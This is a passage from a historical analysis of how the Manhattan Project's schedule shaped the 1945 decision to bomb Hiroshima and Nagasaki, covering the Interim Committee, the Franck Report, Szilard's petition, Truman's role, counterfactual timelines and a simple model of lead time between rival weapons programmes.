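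The bomb had to be ready before Japan surrendered to justify its cost as a wartime weapon. The schedule therefore became more urgent as Japan grew weaker, even though the military need for the bomb was shrinking.

Haste also made the project more expensive. Nobody knew which method of separating uranium would work, so engineers tried several at once, and two of them took about half the budget. In November 1942 the project's leaders skipped the pilot plants for most of their processes and went straight to industrial construction. A slower project could have tried one method at a time and left its sponsors with less spending to justify. The compressed schedule therefore added directly to the momentum toward using the bomb, though it is hard to judge by how much, and a government at peace might never have paid for a bomb.

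Germany's collapse offers a rough test of whether the project still depended on its original purpose. Fear of a German bomb had started the project and drawn many refugee scientists into it. In late 1944 the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies to look for German atomic research, found that Germany had made almost no progress, but work in America did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos that December because Germany was no longer a threat, but the authorities forbade him to discuss his reasons with colleagues.

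On 27 March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb, according to Groves's record of the conversation, quoted in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002). Groves had heard of no one who was, and thought that holding back would damage the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work. Both men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead".

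The project had outlived its first purpose, but that does not prove that momentum led to the bombing of Hiroshima, because the United States was still at war with Japan. In March, American bombers had burned much of Tokyo and killed nearly 100,000 people in one raid. Officials who accepted that raid hardly needed a fear of wasting money to accept destroying a city with a new weapon. Byrnes also hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Any of these reasons might have been enough, so nobody can say how much the spending influenced the decision.

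### Ten weeks in the summer of 1945

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and Groves briefed Truman on the bomb thirteen days later. Almost all the recorded argument about whether and how to use it took place between that meeting and the attack on Hiroshima.

| Date in 1945 | Event | Days before Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Truman receives his first full briefing | 103 |
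| 8 May | The war in Europe ends | 90 |
| 31 May | The Interim Committee discusses how to use the bomb | 67 |
| 11 June | Chicago scientists finish the Franck Report | 56 |
| 21 June | The Interim Committee rejects its main proposal | 46 |
| 16 July | The first test succeeds | 21 |
| 17 July | Leo Szilard completes his petition | 20 |
| 25 July | The Army orders the bombing | 12 |

Stimson had set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its members were senior officials and science administrators, including Byrnes as Truman's representative, and four physicists advised it. Gosling says its tasks included recommending the proper wartime use of the bomb. But Groves recalled that its job was to plan post-war laws and publicity, and that it drifted into discussing the bomb's use. According to the Nuclear Museum, he also said that the committee's purpose was "not so much to obtain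 its advice" as to show that the War Department had not decided alone. If Groves was right, nobody had the specific task of asking whether to use the bomb.

At lunch on 31 May the members considered a demonstration, which would show Japan what the bomb could do before the United States used it on a city. They rejected the idea because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move prisoners of war into the area, and a later attack would lose its shock. Ernest Lawrence, one of the four advisers, had raised the idea. He later said they discussed it for about ten minutes, though a friend remembered him saying an hour. The next day the committee agreed with Byrnes that the United States should bomb Japan as soon as possible. It recommended attacking without warning and chose a war plant surrounded by workers' homes as the target.

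Arthur Compton, another of the advisers, directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had developed the reactors that made plutonium. On 2 June he told his senior staff that the committee existed and would listen to their views. Byers thinks he probably didn't tell them that it was about to recommend using the bomb immediately. Seven scientists, led by the German refugee and Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote a report in nine days. They argued that a surprise attack would cost the United States public support, start an arms race and make international control of atomic weapons harder. They wanted the bomb demonstrated in an uninhabited place, before representatives of other countries.

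Compton forwarded the report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering note that weakened it. He wrote that the scientists had overlooked that forgoing an attack might prolong the war and lead to more deaths, and that without one the world might not see the need for sacrifices to secure peace. Byers points out that the scientists had discussed both points in the report. Compton also promised a quick opinion from the four advisers, who wrote four days later, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." The question depended mostly on Japanese politics, and none of the four was an expert on that subject.

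Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped write Einstein's letter, then tried a petition. The final version, with 70 signatures, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and still refused. Szilard sent it through official channels, but Groves's office held it until 1 August, a week after the bombing order, and it never reached Truman.

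### Chicago had time to talk

Chicago and Los Alamos offer the closest thing to a comparison within the project. Both laboratories employed brilliant physicists under the same general. The best-known protests came from Chicago, which had done most of its work by 1945, while Los Alamos was still racing to finish the bombs.

Groves told NBC that he had kept the Chicago group on hand in case the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, ran into trouble. He said they were "not as busy as the others" and so had time for "academic discussions" about whether it was wrong to use the bomb. Byers describes the same difference in pace without Groves's scorn. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, said shortly before he died that in the race against the clock he had forgotten to think about why he had joined the project.

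In July 1944 Los Alamos gave up on its first design for a plutonium bomb and reorganised around implosion, a much harder method that uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. That same month, the Chicago scientists issued a study of the future of atomic energy, including its international control.

But the two laboratories differed in other ways. Szilard worked in Chicago, and he had been trying to reach presidents since 1939. He wrote the petition and sat on Franck's committee, so without him there would probably have been no petition. But he does not account for all of the scientists' activity. John Simpson, a younger Chicago physicist, recalled that he and his friends began their own discussions without knowing about those of the senior scientists. They carried on despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. In July, scientists at Clinton Laboratories in Oak Ridge,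 Tennessee, where the experimental reactor had also finished most of its wartime work, petitioned for a demonstration too.

Groves had another explanation, which was that the objectors were mostly people who hated Germany but did not feel the same way about Japan, and that they spoke up only after Germany had surrendered. Many of the refugees had joined because of Hitler. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, told Makhijani that until the surrender he had believed Germany was the first target. But this cannot explain the difference between the laboratories, since Los Alamos also had many refugees, and only three of the seven people on Franck's committee came from Europe. And Szilard had warned of the bomb's dangers in March, two months before Germany surrendered, though he was then thinking mainly of future attacks on American cities.

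Secrecy and leadership probably mattered more than the schedule. The Interim Committee let its four advisers tell their colleagues that it had met, and the Franck Report followed directly from a briefing by one of them, Arthur Compton. Another adviser, J. Robert Oppenheimer, directed Los Alamos and had been helping to plan the attack. When Szilard sent his petition there, Edward Teller decided not to circulate it, and later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it. Scientists at Los Alamos did have time for some discussion. Robert Wilson, who led a research group there, remembered calling a meeting about what the bomb would mean for civilisation. Oppenheimer came and argued for finishing the bomb, so that the world would know about it when planning the peace.

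Groves had his own reasons to describe the protesters as idle. If only people with nothing to do had doubts, then busy people had been right to get on with the job. He did not mean that people judge better when they have time to think. Still, Byers's account and the laboratory's own schedule confirm that Chicago had less to do.

The Chicago scientists had spare time but still did not agree. On 12 July Compton had 150 of them polled on five options. The largest group, 46 per cent, wanted a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender, wording that could cover an attack on a city. Another 15 per cent favoured using the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily, and most of the rest preferred a harmless demonstration. The spare months seem to have helped scientists who already had doubts to meet and put those doubts in writing. There is less reason to think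 that a quieter summer at Los Alamos would have produced a similar protest, especially with Oppenheimer against it.

### Whether more time would have helped the protesters

For the Franck report, the scientists' lack of access to the president mattered more than the lack of time. Franck's committee finished the report 56 days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Interim Committee took ten of those days to reject it. Truman never heard about the proposal for a demonstration, although Stimson met with him several times in June and July and could have told him.

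The schedule may be only part of the reason Szilard's petition did not reach Truman. Szilard finished it only eight days before the bombing order, when Truman was already in Germany for the Potsdam conference with Churchill and Stalin. A month's delay in the schedule might have given the petition a chance to reach him, but it might also have reached him if the general who received it had passed it on promptly.

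Szilard had tried earlier to reach the president. In March Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died with the letter unopened on his desk. Truman's staff later sent Szilard to Byrnes, who was thinking about how the bomb might influence the Soviet Union and showed him little sympathy.

Even people with time and access to leaders could fail to change policy. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 and urged them to be open with other countries about the bomb, but they turned him down. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, had joined the Interim Committee's recommendation on 1 June. On 27 June he wrote to Stimson's office that Japan should have two or three days' warning. The four weeks in between seem to have given him time to reconsider, but nobody changed the plan.

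Marshall, the country's most powerful soldier, is the only top official whose doubts about attacking cities appear in records from before Hiroshima, according to History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* (2015). On 29 May he suggested hitting a purely military target first and then warning civilians to leave the industrial cities, but he did not press the point. His case and Bard's suggest that the main obstacle to alternatives was that the people in charge wanted to use the bomb quickly, and that a longer discussion would not have changed their reasons.

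The Americans could have waited to use the atomic bomb. Wellerstein notes in *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings?* (2015) that the invasion of Japan was not due until November. Factories would have supplied at least one more bomb in August and three or four in September, so a failed demonstration would still have left plenty of bombs for an attack. Wellerstein does not claim that a demonstration would have worked. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, thought one would have taken months to arrange. He also thought that a Japanese observer at the desert test would not have advised surrender, because a device on a tower did not prove that the Americans could deliver one by air.

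Groves's strongest argument was that more people would die if the United States waited. He told NBC that the country was losing about 250 men a day in the Pacific. At that rate, 2,500 would have died during a ten-day delay, and almost 22,000 between 6 August and 1 November. The August figure was probably much lower, since the battle of Okinawa had ended in June. But people were also dying every day in the parts of Asia that Japan occupied, and Groves did not count them. Even a short delay would therefore have meant more deaths, although nothing in the invasion plan required an atomic attack in the first week of August.

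### Three days between the bombs

Under the order of 25 July, the air force was to drop the first bomb as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August, and further bombs on the listed cities as soon as the project's staff had them ready. Nobody had to make a new decision before each attack, so the bombing would continue until someone in authority stopped it.

Bad weather over Japan delayed the Hiroshima mission until 6 August. Commanders in the Pacific had planned the next mission for 11 August but moved it up to 9 August because forecasters expected more bad weather. The crew could not see Kokura, the intended target, so they flew on to Nagasaki.

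Wellerstein thinks the three days between the bombings were barely enough for Japan's leaders to confirm that the weapon was atomic, let alone decide what to do about it. The physicist Yoshio Nishina reached Hiroshima to investigate on 8 August. Japan's six most senior leaders met to discuss surrender the next morning and heard about Nagasaki during the meeting. In the ratio *T*/*D*, the time between technical steps (*T*) had fallen to three days, while the time Japan's leaders needed for one round of deliberation (*D*) was longer.

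The Soviet Union had just declared war on Japan, and it invaded Manchuria in the first hours of 9 August. Emperor Hirohito told his ministers to accept defeat in the early hours of 10 August, and Japan offered to surrender that day if he could keep his position. If the second atomic bombing mission had kept its original date, the offer might have arrived before the aircraft took off. This is uncertain because historians disagree about whether Hirohito would have acted so soon after Hiroshima and the Soviet attack alone. The possibility still matters because tens of thousands of people died at Nagasaki, and a different weather forecast would have been enough to keep the mission on its original date.

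Truman may not have expected the second attack so soon. On 24 July Stimson showed him a telegram that scheduled the first bomb "of tested type" for about 6 August and the next for about 24 August. The tested type was the plutonium bomb. The telegram left out the untested uranium bomb, which was also almost ready and destroyed Hiroshima. A reader who missed the distinction between the two types would have expected one bomb in early August and then a gap of over two weeks. Wellerstein thinks it is unclear whether Truman understood that two bombs would be dropped in quick succession. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility* puts the book's conclusion more bluntly, writing that Truman "almost certainly had no clue".

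The same telegram forecast perhaps three bombs in September and seven or more in December. Under the July order, the average gap between attacks would have shrunk from ten days to less than five without another decision from the president.

On 10 August Groves wrote to Marshall that a third bomb would be ready to drop by 17 or 18 August, about a week earlier than planned. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority (*Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, The President and the Bomb). That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that the president found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible, and did not like killing "all those kids".

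Groves later claimed some of the credit, saying he had chosen to hold back the material for the third bomb, but Wellerstein finds that the documents show Groves doing all he could to get it ready. A single instruction was enough to stop the attacks. The president could still control the bomb despite the program's momentum, but only if he knew what was happening and chose to interfere.

### Did Truman decide?

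Truman always said that he had made the decision. In a speech to journalists in December 1945 he called it "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make". In a later letter to his sister, quoted in a book from Abramis, he wrote that he had ordered the bombing himself. His daughter Margaret denied that he had made a snap decision and said he wrestled with the question in June. Some historians date his decision to 1 June, when Byrnes went to see him after the Interim Committee's meeting.

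Groves, who worked closely with Stimson throughout, gave a less dramatic account. He wrote in his memoir that Truman's decision was "one of non-interference", and he told NBC that the president had never ordered the bombing in a formal paper. Groves wrote the order himself, and Stimson and Marshall approved it. Groves still insisted that Truman could have stopped everything simply by saying so.

According to a summary of Wellerstein's book by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society (2025), Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb, and his one major choice was to spare Kyoto, Japan's ancient capital, a choice he did not fully understand. Groves wanted Kyoto as the first target, partly because it was large enough to show the bomb's full effect. Stimson refused. Groves asked him again at least half a dozen times, and in July Stimson secured Truman's support. Truman then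 wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, "not women and children". Hiroshima had a large army headquarters, but it was also full of civilians.

Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars have not taken this entry at face value. Truman might have been deceiving himself or writing for posterity. Wellerstein thinks it more likely that Truman mistakenly believed the choice between Kyoto and Hiroshima was between a city and a military base. *The Burden of the Bomb*, a review in The Cipher Brief, describes this as "deciding without actually choosing". Truman's halt on 10 August fits Wellerstein's reading well, because it came soon after reports of the destruction reached him. It does not prove that reading, since he could have known that civilians would die and still been shocked by the number.

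Truman had 103 days between his first full briefing and Hiroshima, and neither side in this dispute describes him as having run out of time. In that 45-minute briefing he had to take in a 23-page report on the whole project, and he complained that he did not like reading papers. Kennedy had less than a week in October 1962, but he spent much of it in meetings where people proposed alternatives and argued about them in front of him. Truman's advisers brought him a plan they had already agreed on, and nobody asked him to choose between bombing a city and doing something else. An extra year before the bomb was ready would have helped him little unless someone had used it to ask him to make that choice.

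## If the atomic bomb had come earlier or later

Nine months after American officials first favoured Truk as a target for the atomic bomb, American carrier aircraft wrecked the Japanese base there. By the time the bomb was ready, there was no reason to drop it on Truk. A different completion date would have changed the state of the war, the leaders who controlled the bomb and the targets within reach. A faster or slower project might therefore have led to a different decision, even if having more or less time to think made no difference.

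| Scenario | Change to the timeline | Time from fission to first test or attack | Circumstances on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb in July 1944 | Same start, earlier finish | 5.6 years | Roosevelt in office, Germany and Japan both fighting |
| Slow plutonium | Same start, later finish for one of two types of bomb | 6.6 years for uranium, 6.8 for plutonium | Soviet Union at war with Japan, American invasion close |
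| No wartime sprint | Same start, much later finish | Perhaps 10 to 15 years | Peace, or the Cold War |
| Late start | Later start, same finish | 3.3 years | As in actual history |

### A bomb in July 1944

Wellerstein thinks that if the Americans had been convinced in 1940, instead of 1941, that a bomb was worth pursuing, they might have had a device ready by July 1944. Ulvr (2024) quotes this suggestion and rejects it in *Bez roznětu*, a Czech study of alternative histories of the bomb.

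Ulvr points out that the American project relied on British findings and later on British scientists. He also denies that the Americans were ignoring the bomb in 1940. The Uranium Committee received its first $6,000 in November 1939, and by July 1940 it was getting hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the country was still at peace. Oppenheimer said in 1945 that the wartime project had harvested the fruits of earlier research.

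Hundreds of thousands of dollars is very little beside what the project eventually cost, so an earlier commitment would surely have helped. But Wellerstein's date moves the whole schedule a year earlier, which assumes that every problem would have taken no longer to solve with a year's less science to draw on. In October 1940 nobody had discovered plutonium, which chemists in California identified the following February. Ord (2022) grades the steps towards a bomb by difficulty, and gives the top grade only to those that took many years of scientific work around the world or the largest industrial project ever undertaken. More money in 1940 could have started the factories sooner, but it might not have sped up the science by as much.

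A bomb in 1944 seemed plausible at the time. In June 1942 Bush told Roosevelt to expect one by early 1944, before the Allies landed in France. A year later he expected it in January 1945. The forecast of August 1944 gave the project another year, and according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, only the project's greatest optimists would have predicted even that.

In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argues that the United States would have had a bomb a year earlier if Groves had enriched uranium in centrifuges, which spin the heavier atoms outwards, instead of by gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through membranes. Benford thinks six more months of work would have solved the engineering problems "without question". That is far too confident, since engineers did not run uranium centrifuges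 on an industrial scale until the late 1950s at the earliest. The first bomb also did not depend on diffusion alone. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, reported that a third method, electromagnetic separation, had so far purified the uranium by itself.

Late 1944 is easier to defend than July 1944 as the earliest date for a finished bomb. But even if Wellerstein's July date is right, development would have been only about 15 per cent shorter, and the year saved would have been in 1940 and 1941, when nobody in the American government was debating how to use a bomb. Almost any difference in the decision to use it would therefore have come from having the bomb earlier in the war rather than from developing it faster.

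### Germany as a target

In July 1944 Allied armies had just landed in France, and German flying bombs were hitting London. The Alsos mission had not yet discovered that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. Japan was also harder to reach than it would be a year later. American forces were still fighting for the Pacific islands from which B-29 bombers would attack Japanese cities, and the B-29s based in China could reach only south-western Japan.

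The main evidence that Roosevelt might have used the bomb on Germany comes from a meeting at the end of December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge, a German counter-attack that had shaken the Allies. Groves recalled in his NBC interview that the president asked him whether he could bomb Germany as well as Japan. Groves said he argued against it. There were no B-29s in Europe, and he thought the Germans would run any risk to shoot down a new type of aircraft and study it. Borrowing a British bomber would have made the attack a joint operation. He told Roosevelt he would do it if the war demanded it, but he gave the idea little thought because he was sure Germany would collapse first.

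Groves's memory is not strong evidence, because he was speaking almost twenty years later and the story changed as he retold it. In his 1962 memoir, Groves wrote that Roosevelt wanted the bombs ready for Germany if the war there was still going on. According to *Time* magazine, Groves also claimed to have promised the president, "We can and will do it", which is hard to reconcile with the objections he described to NBC. *Time* presented the story as an answer to the charge that the United States had been willing to bomb Asians but not white Europeans, so Groves had a reason to stress Roosevelt's willingness to bomb Germany. Stimson, who was also at the meeting, did not mention targets in his diary, and neither did Groves in the note he made at the time. The core of the story is still believable, because a president alarmed by a setback might well ask whether his most expensive weapon could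 help.

In April 1945 Groves wrote that Japan had always been the expected target. This fits the May 1943 discussion, but in August 1943 Bush was still warning Roosevelt that Germany might get the bomb first and that the United States might have to survive the first blows. If the bomb had been ready while officials still believed this, they would have seen it as a way to deter or preempt a German attack.

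The shortage of aircraft was partly a result of the schedule. A letter to Groves of 19 May 1944 (National Security Archive, 1944) lists only two aircraft that could carry the plutonium bomb without major changes, the B-29 and the British Lancaster. The physicist Norman Ramsey had suggested the Lancaster the previous autumn, but Groves wanted an American bomber. Ulvr notes that a B-29 landed in Britain in March 1944 on its way to India, so no fundamental obstacle kept B-29s out of Europe. If officials had expected a bomb by July 1944, they would have had good reason to prepare a bomber for it. A counterfactual in which the bomb arrives a year earlier but the aircraft plans stay the same therefore breaks Levy's rule that a counterfactual's assumptions must be consistent with each other.

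Roosevelt would also have needed Churchill's consent, because in August 1943 each country had promised not to use the bomb on anyone without the other's agreement. Churchill might have readily agreed. In July 1944 he asked his military chiefs to seriously consider using poison gas on Germany, and dropped the idea only when they advised against it. British and American bombers had already burned much of Hamburg and killed tens of thousands of people there.

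An atomic attack on Germany in 1944 is therefore plausible, though the evidence does not make it likely. One could also have happened in 1945 without any change to the bomb's schedule. In January 1945 Allied planners thought Germany would probably surrender between 30 June and 1 November, according to the conference records in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*. The first uranium bomb was due on 1 August. If Germany had held out for three more months, Truman would have had to decide whether to use the bomb there.

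### A slower plutonium programme

The uranium and plutonium bombs were on separate schedules in 1945. The uranium bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. The plutonium bomb needed implosion, and Gosling notes that without a breakthrough in that technique plutonium would have had no part in wartime planning.

In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert S. Norris' Interview* (2013), Groves's biographer Robert Norris says that from February to May 1945 Groves pressed DuPont, which ran the Hanford reactors, to produce plutonium faster. DuPont ran the reactors above their intended power, pushed the uranium rods out sooner and let them cool for less time before extracting the plutonium. On DuPont's original schedule, Norris says, there would not have been enough plutonium for the test until mid-October or for a combat bomb until mid-November or later.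 He doesn't show his calculation, so the exact month is uncertain, but a delay of several months is believable.

The uranium bomb would not have been affected. In April, Groves expected the first one to be ready around 1 August, without a full test beforehand. He expected the second before the end of the year and others about every 60 days. The attack on Hiroshima could have gone ahead as planned, but there would have been no plutonium bomb to drop on Nagasaki three days later.

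The wait for a second bomb would have depended on how else Los Alamos could use uranium. Groves (1945), in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, forecast about ten bombs by the end of October, of which seven needed plutonium. The other three were the Hiroshima bomb and two weaker ones, due in September and October, that would use uranium in the implosion design. But Los Alamos had shown that implosion worked by testing it with plutonium in July. Without that test, the scientists would have had to trust an untried design or use up scarce uranium testing it. The second attack could hardly have come before September, and might not have come until December.

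If plutonium production had been slower, the Americans would have had to wait before dropping a second bomb, and a gap of even four weeks would have mattered. Japan's leaders could have confirmed what had destroyed Hiroshima, absorbed the Soviet attack of 9 August and argued about surrender before another bomb fell. Truman could have halted the atomic attacks after one city had been destroyed instead of two. Wellerstein suggests that waiting more than three days after Hiroshima might at least have been humane.

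Groves, however, wrote in his memoir that the second blow should follow the first quickly, so that the Japanese had no time to recover their balance. He might therefore have proposed holding back the uranium bomb until a second bomb was ready. Truman would also have met Stalin at Potsdam without knowing that any atomic bomb worked, and might have been more eager for Soviet help against Japan. Even so, this is the most trustworthy of the four counterfactuals, because the change is small, the reason for it is well documented and the consequences follow within days.

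### When Japan would have surrendered

The uranium could also have been late. Enrichment at Oak Ridge improved greatly only in the winter of 1944–45, partly, OSTI reports, because an officer named Kenneth Nichols coordinated the complicated flow of material between three plants. If neither type of bomb had been ready until mid-November, the Soviet attack on Japan and the planned American invasion would have come first. Stalin had promised to attack within about three months of Germany's defeat, and in July he told Truman to expect him by mid-August. American troops were due to land on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November.

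Historians still disagree about whether Japan would have been fighting by then. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before 1 November 1945 even without the bomb, the Soviet attack or an invasion plan. More recently, Edward Fuller reached a similar conclusion from economic data, arguing that the American blockade had left Japan almost without oil. Replying to Fuller in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, Bernstein (2023) objects that surrender is a political act. Leaders facing defeat may deny the facts or put their own survival first, so oil figures cannot show when Japan's leaders would have surrendered.

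The fuel figures are also unreliable. According to Bernstein, American investigators estimated that Japan had 1.156 million barrels of aviation fuel on 1 July 1945 and had used about 200,000 a month during the battle for Okinawa. At that rate the fuel would have lasted until late December. But the investigators could find only 316,000 barrels, which would have run out in mid-August.

Japanese leaders' statements are better evidence, but historians interpret them differently. On 12 August the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, called the atomic bomb and the Soviet attack "gifts from the gods" because they allowed the government to surrender without admitting how bad conditions were at home. Fuller takes this as a sign that fear of unrest was already pushing the government towards peace, but the historian Sadao Asada used a similar statement to argue that without the bomb the leaders would have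 had no acceptable excuse to surrender in August.

American commanders' later opinions help even less. Several admirals and generals said after the war that the bomb had been unnecessary. Bernstein finds no good evidence that any of the best known opposed it before Hiroshima, and most had an interest in claiming their own service had already won. Admiral Chester Nimitz was eager for more atomic attacks after Nagasaki, though he later condemned the bombing. Japan's offer to surrender on 10 August surprised Truman and his advisers.

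Bernstein thinks Soviet entry and softer surrender terms, on top of the blockade and conventional bombing, might well have ended the war before November. That seems reasonable, but Truman had not decided to soften the terms, and he might have been less willing to do so with an invasion force already assembling.

If Japan had surrendered by then, governments would have made their first decisions about a finished atomic bomb in peacetime. If Japan had still been fighting, the bomb might have become a battlefield weapon. After Nagasaki, General Marshall considered saving bombs to support the landings on Kyushu. Groves had already told him that a bomb dropped on enemy lines would wipe out resistance over an area 2,000 feet across, and that American troops could move through the site immediately. Groves expected no harmful radioactivity on the ground. He was wrong, and soldiers might have discovered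 this by crossing contaminated ground. Armies might also have come to see the bomb as a large artillery shell.

If the war had ended later, many other people would have died. Bernstein cites an estimate of about 100,000 deaths a week, many of them civilians in Japanese-occupied Asia. That comes to more than a million deaths over the eleven weeks from 15 August to 31 October. Other historians' estimates are nearer 100,000 to 250,000 a month. Even the lower figure would mean about 250,000 deaths over the same period, more than most estimates of the number killed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

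### A bomb built in peacetime

A government with no war to win would have built the bomb far more slowly. Norris says that producing plutonium would have taken several more years if engineers had built pilot plants first, as they normally do. That suggests a first bomb between about 1948 and 1950.

Delaying the bomb until after Stalin's death in March 1953 requires a bigger change, in which the United States barely tries to build one. This is conceivable. At its peak the Manhattan Project consumed about 0.4 per cent of the country's output, and Congress would have been much less willing to spend that in peacetime. The United States also rushed to build the bomb largely because of a mistaken fear of a German one. In the summer of 1942 Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, but that same summer German leaders decided against a large programme, partly because it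 would finish too late to affect the war. If American intelligence had learned of this decision, Roosevelt might have reached the same conclusion about his own project.

Makhijani (2025), in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, puts the turning point in December 1944. The Americans knew by then that Germany had no workable project but sped up their own anyway, which Makhijani argues closed off a future without nuclear weapons. However, the United States had already built most of its plants, and Soviet spies had been reporting on them. Slowing down could have kept the bomb out of the war with Japan, but several governments would still have known that it was feasible.

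Another country might also have finished first. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima led Stalin to order a crash programme. Norris cites an estimate that spying on the Americans saved Soviet scientists 18 months to two years, and he thinks the biggest secret was that a bomb could work. Without an American project to copy, the Soviets might have needed six years. At that pace, they would have finished in 1951, with Stalin still in power, if they had begun in earnest in 1945, or in 1954 if they had waited until relations with the West collapsed in 1948.

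If the bomb had arrived in the early 1950s, people could have discussed it before anyone used it, and the Soviet Union could have had leaders less suspicious than Stalin. But there would also have been two hostile alliances that had just fought each other in Korea, and both might have acquired the bomb within a year or two. Nobody would have seen what it did to a city, and its first use might then have come in a war between two countries that each had dozens of bombs.

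Longer chains of speculation are weaker still. *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, an essay on nuclear power, suggests that without the Second World War commercial reactors would have come later, on a sounder footing, and eventually spread more widely. That may be true, but removing the war changes so much else that nobody could attribute the result to the bomb's timing. A bomb in 1953 presents the same problem, because the interval doubles, the date moves by eight years, and the leaders, alliances and purpose of the weapon all change.

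### The same date after a later start

A little algebra separates the effect of haste from the effect of the date. Let *P*(*d*, *t*) be the chance that leaders drop the bomb on a city if development takes *d* years and ends in year *t*. The difference between a bomb in July 1944 and what actually happened is

*P*(5.6, 1944) − *P*(6.6, 1945) = [*P*(5.6, 1944) − *P*(5.6, 1945)] + [*P*(5.6, 1945) − *P*(6.6, 1945)].

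If work on the atomic bomb had started on the same date but finished a year earlier, both the bomb's arrival date and the length of its development would have changed. People who imagine an earlier bomb usually discuss only the combined effect of these two changes. A later start with the same finish date would show the effect of a shorter development on its own.

The simplest way to imagine a faster timeline is to have scientists discover fission in April 1942 and still finish the bomb in July 1945. But this changes more than the time available. Physicists published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so everyone knew that everyone else knew about it. If fission had been discovered in wartime Berlin, it would probably have stayed secret, and the Americans might never have started a bomb project. If it had been discovered in secret in California, they would have had much less reason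 to fear a German bomb. The project would also have had to run twice as fast as the real one, which already had almost unlimited money.

A cleaner version of this counterfactual compresses only the last stage. Suppose each step in the summer of 1945 had come half as many days before Hiroshima as it did, while people still thought and wrote at their usual speed. The Interim Committee's discussion of the bomb's use would have moved from 31 May to 3 July, and the Army's bombing order from 25 July to 31 July.

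| Event | Actual date in 1945 | Date if the technical schedule were halved |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee discusses use | 31 May | 3 July |
| Franck Report finished | 11 June | 14 July |
| Committee rejects its main proposal | 21 June | 24 July |
| Ralph Bard asks for a warning to Japan | 27 June | 30 July |
| Army orders the bombing | 25 July | 31 July |
| Hiroshima | 6 August | 6 August |
| Szilard completes his petition | 17 July | 19 August |

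The scientists in Chicago would still have had time to write their report, and the committee could still have rejected it a week before the order. Bard would have objected the day before the order. Only the petition would have come too late, and in reality it never reached Truman.

Compressing the schedule further would have removed more of the debate. The committee met 55 days before the bombing order, and the Franck Report took 21 days to write and reject. If the schedule had been more than about 2.6 times as fast (55 ÷ 21), the order would have gone out before the committee finished with the report. At ten times the speed, the committee would have met less than six days before the order, and nobody outside it could have objected in time. But the officials who mattered actually heard most of these objections in the summer of 1945 and kept to their plan, so removing the objections would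 probably not have changed the decision.

This calculation leaves out what people might have done with the earlier years, and it leaves out any change in momentum. A faster project would have cost more and put its sponsors under greater pressure to use the bomb. Both omissions make haste look less important than it might have been, although officials chose to use the bomb even without the added pressure.

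The date the bomb was ready probably affected its first use more than the length of its development did. An earlier bomb might have been dropped on Germany, and a later one might have been dropped on soldiers in Kyushu or not been used at all, mainly because the war would have been at a different stage. The clearest example of development time itself making a difference is a delay to the plutonium bomb. This would have lengthened development by only a few months, and for only one of the two bombs, but it would have given Truman and Japan's leaders weeks instead of three days to respond to Hiroshima.

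## Rivals and lead time: international control and the hydrogen bomb

The United States could have waited weeks before dropping a second atomic bomb on Japan, because Japan had no bomb and no prospect of building one. A pause is riskier when another country is working on the same weapon. *Lead time* is how long the first developer has before a rival reaches the same capability. If the rival keeps working at the same pace, the leader can pause for at most that long before the rival catches up.

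Say that the leader needs *a* more years to finish a weapon and the rival needs *b*. If the leader then becomes *k* times faster and the rival *m* times faster, the lead is

*b*/*m* − *a*/*k*.

The table gives the results for a leader who needs four years and a rival who needs six.

| Who becomes twice as fast | Leader finishes after | Rival finishes after | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years |
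| Both | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| Leader only | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| Rival only | 4 years | 3 years | The rival finishes a year earlier |

The leader's lead shrinks in proportion when something compresses development for everyone, such as a published discovery or a better scientific instrument, but grows when only the leader speeds up, for example through a secret crash programme. People who call for a national sprint usually expect it to speed up only their own country.

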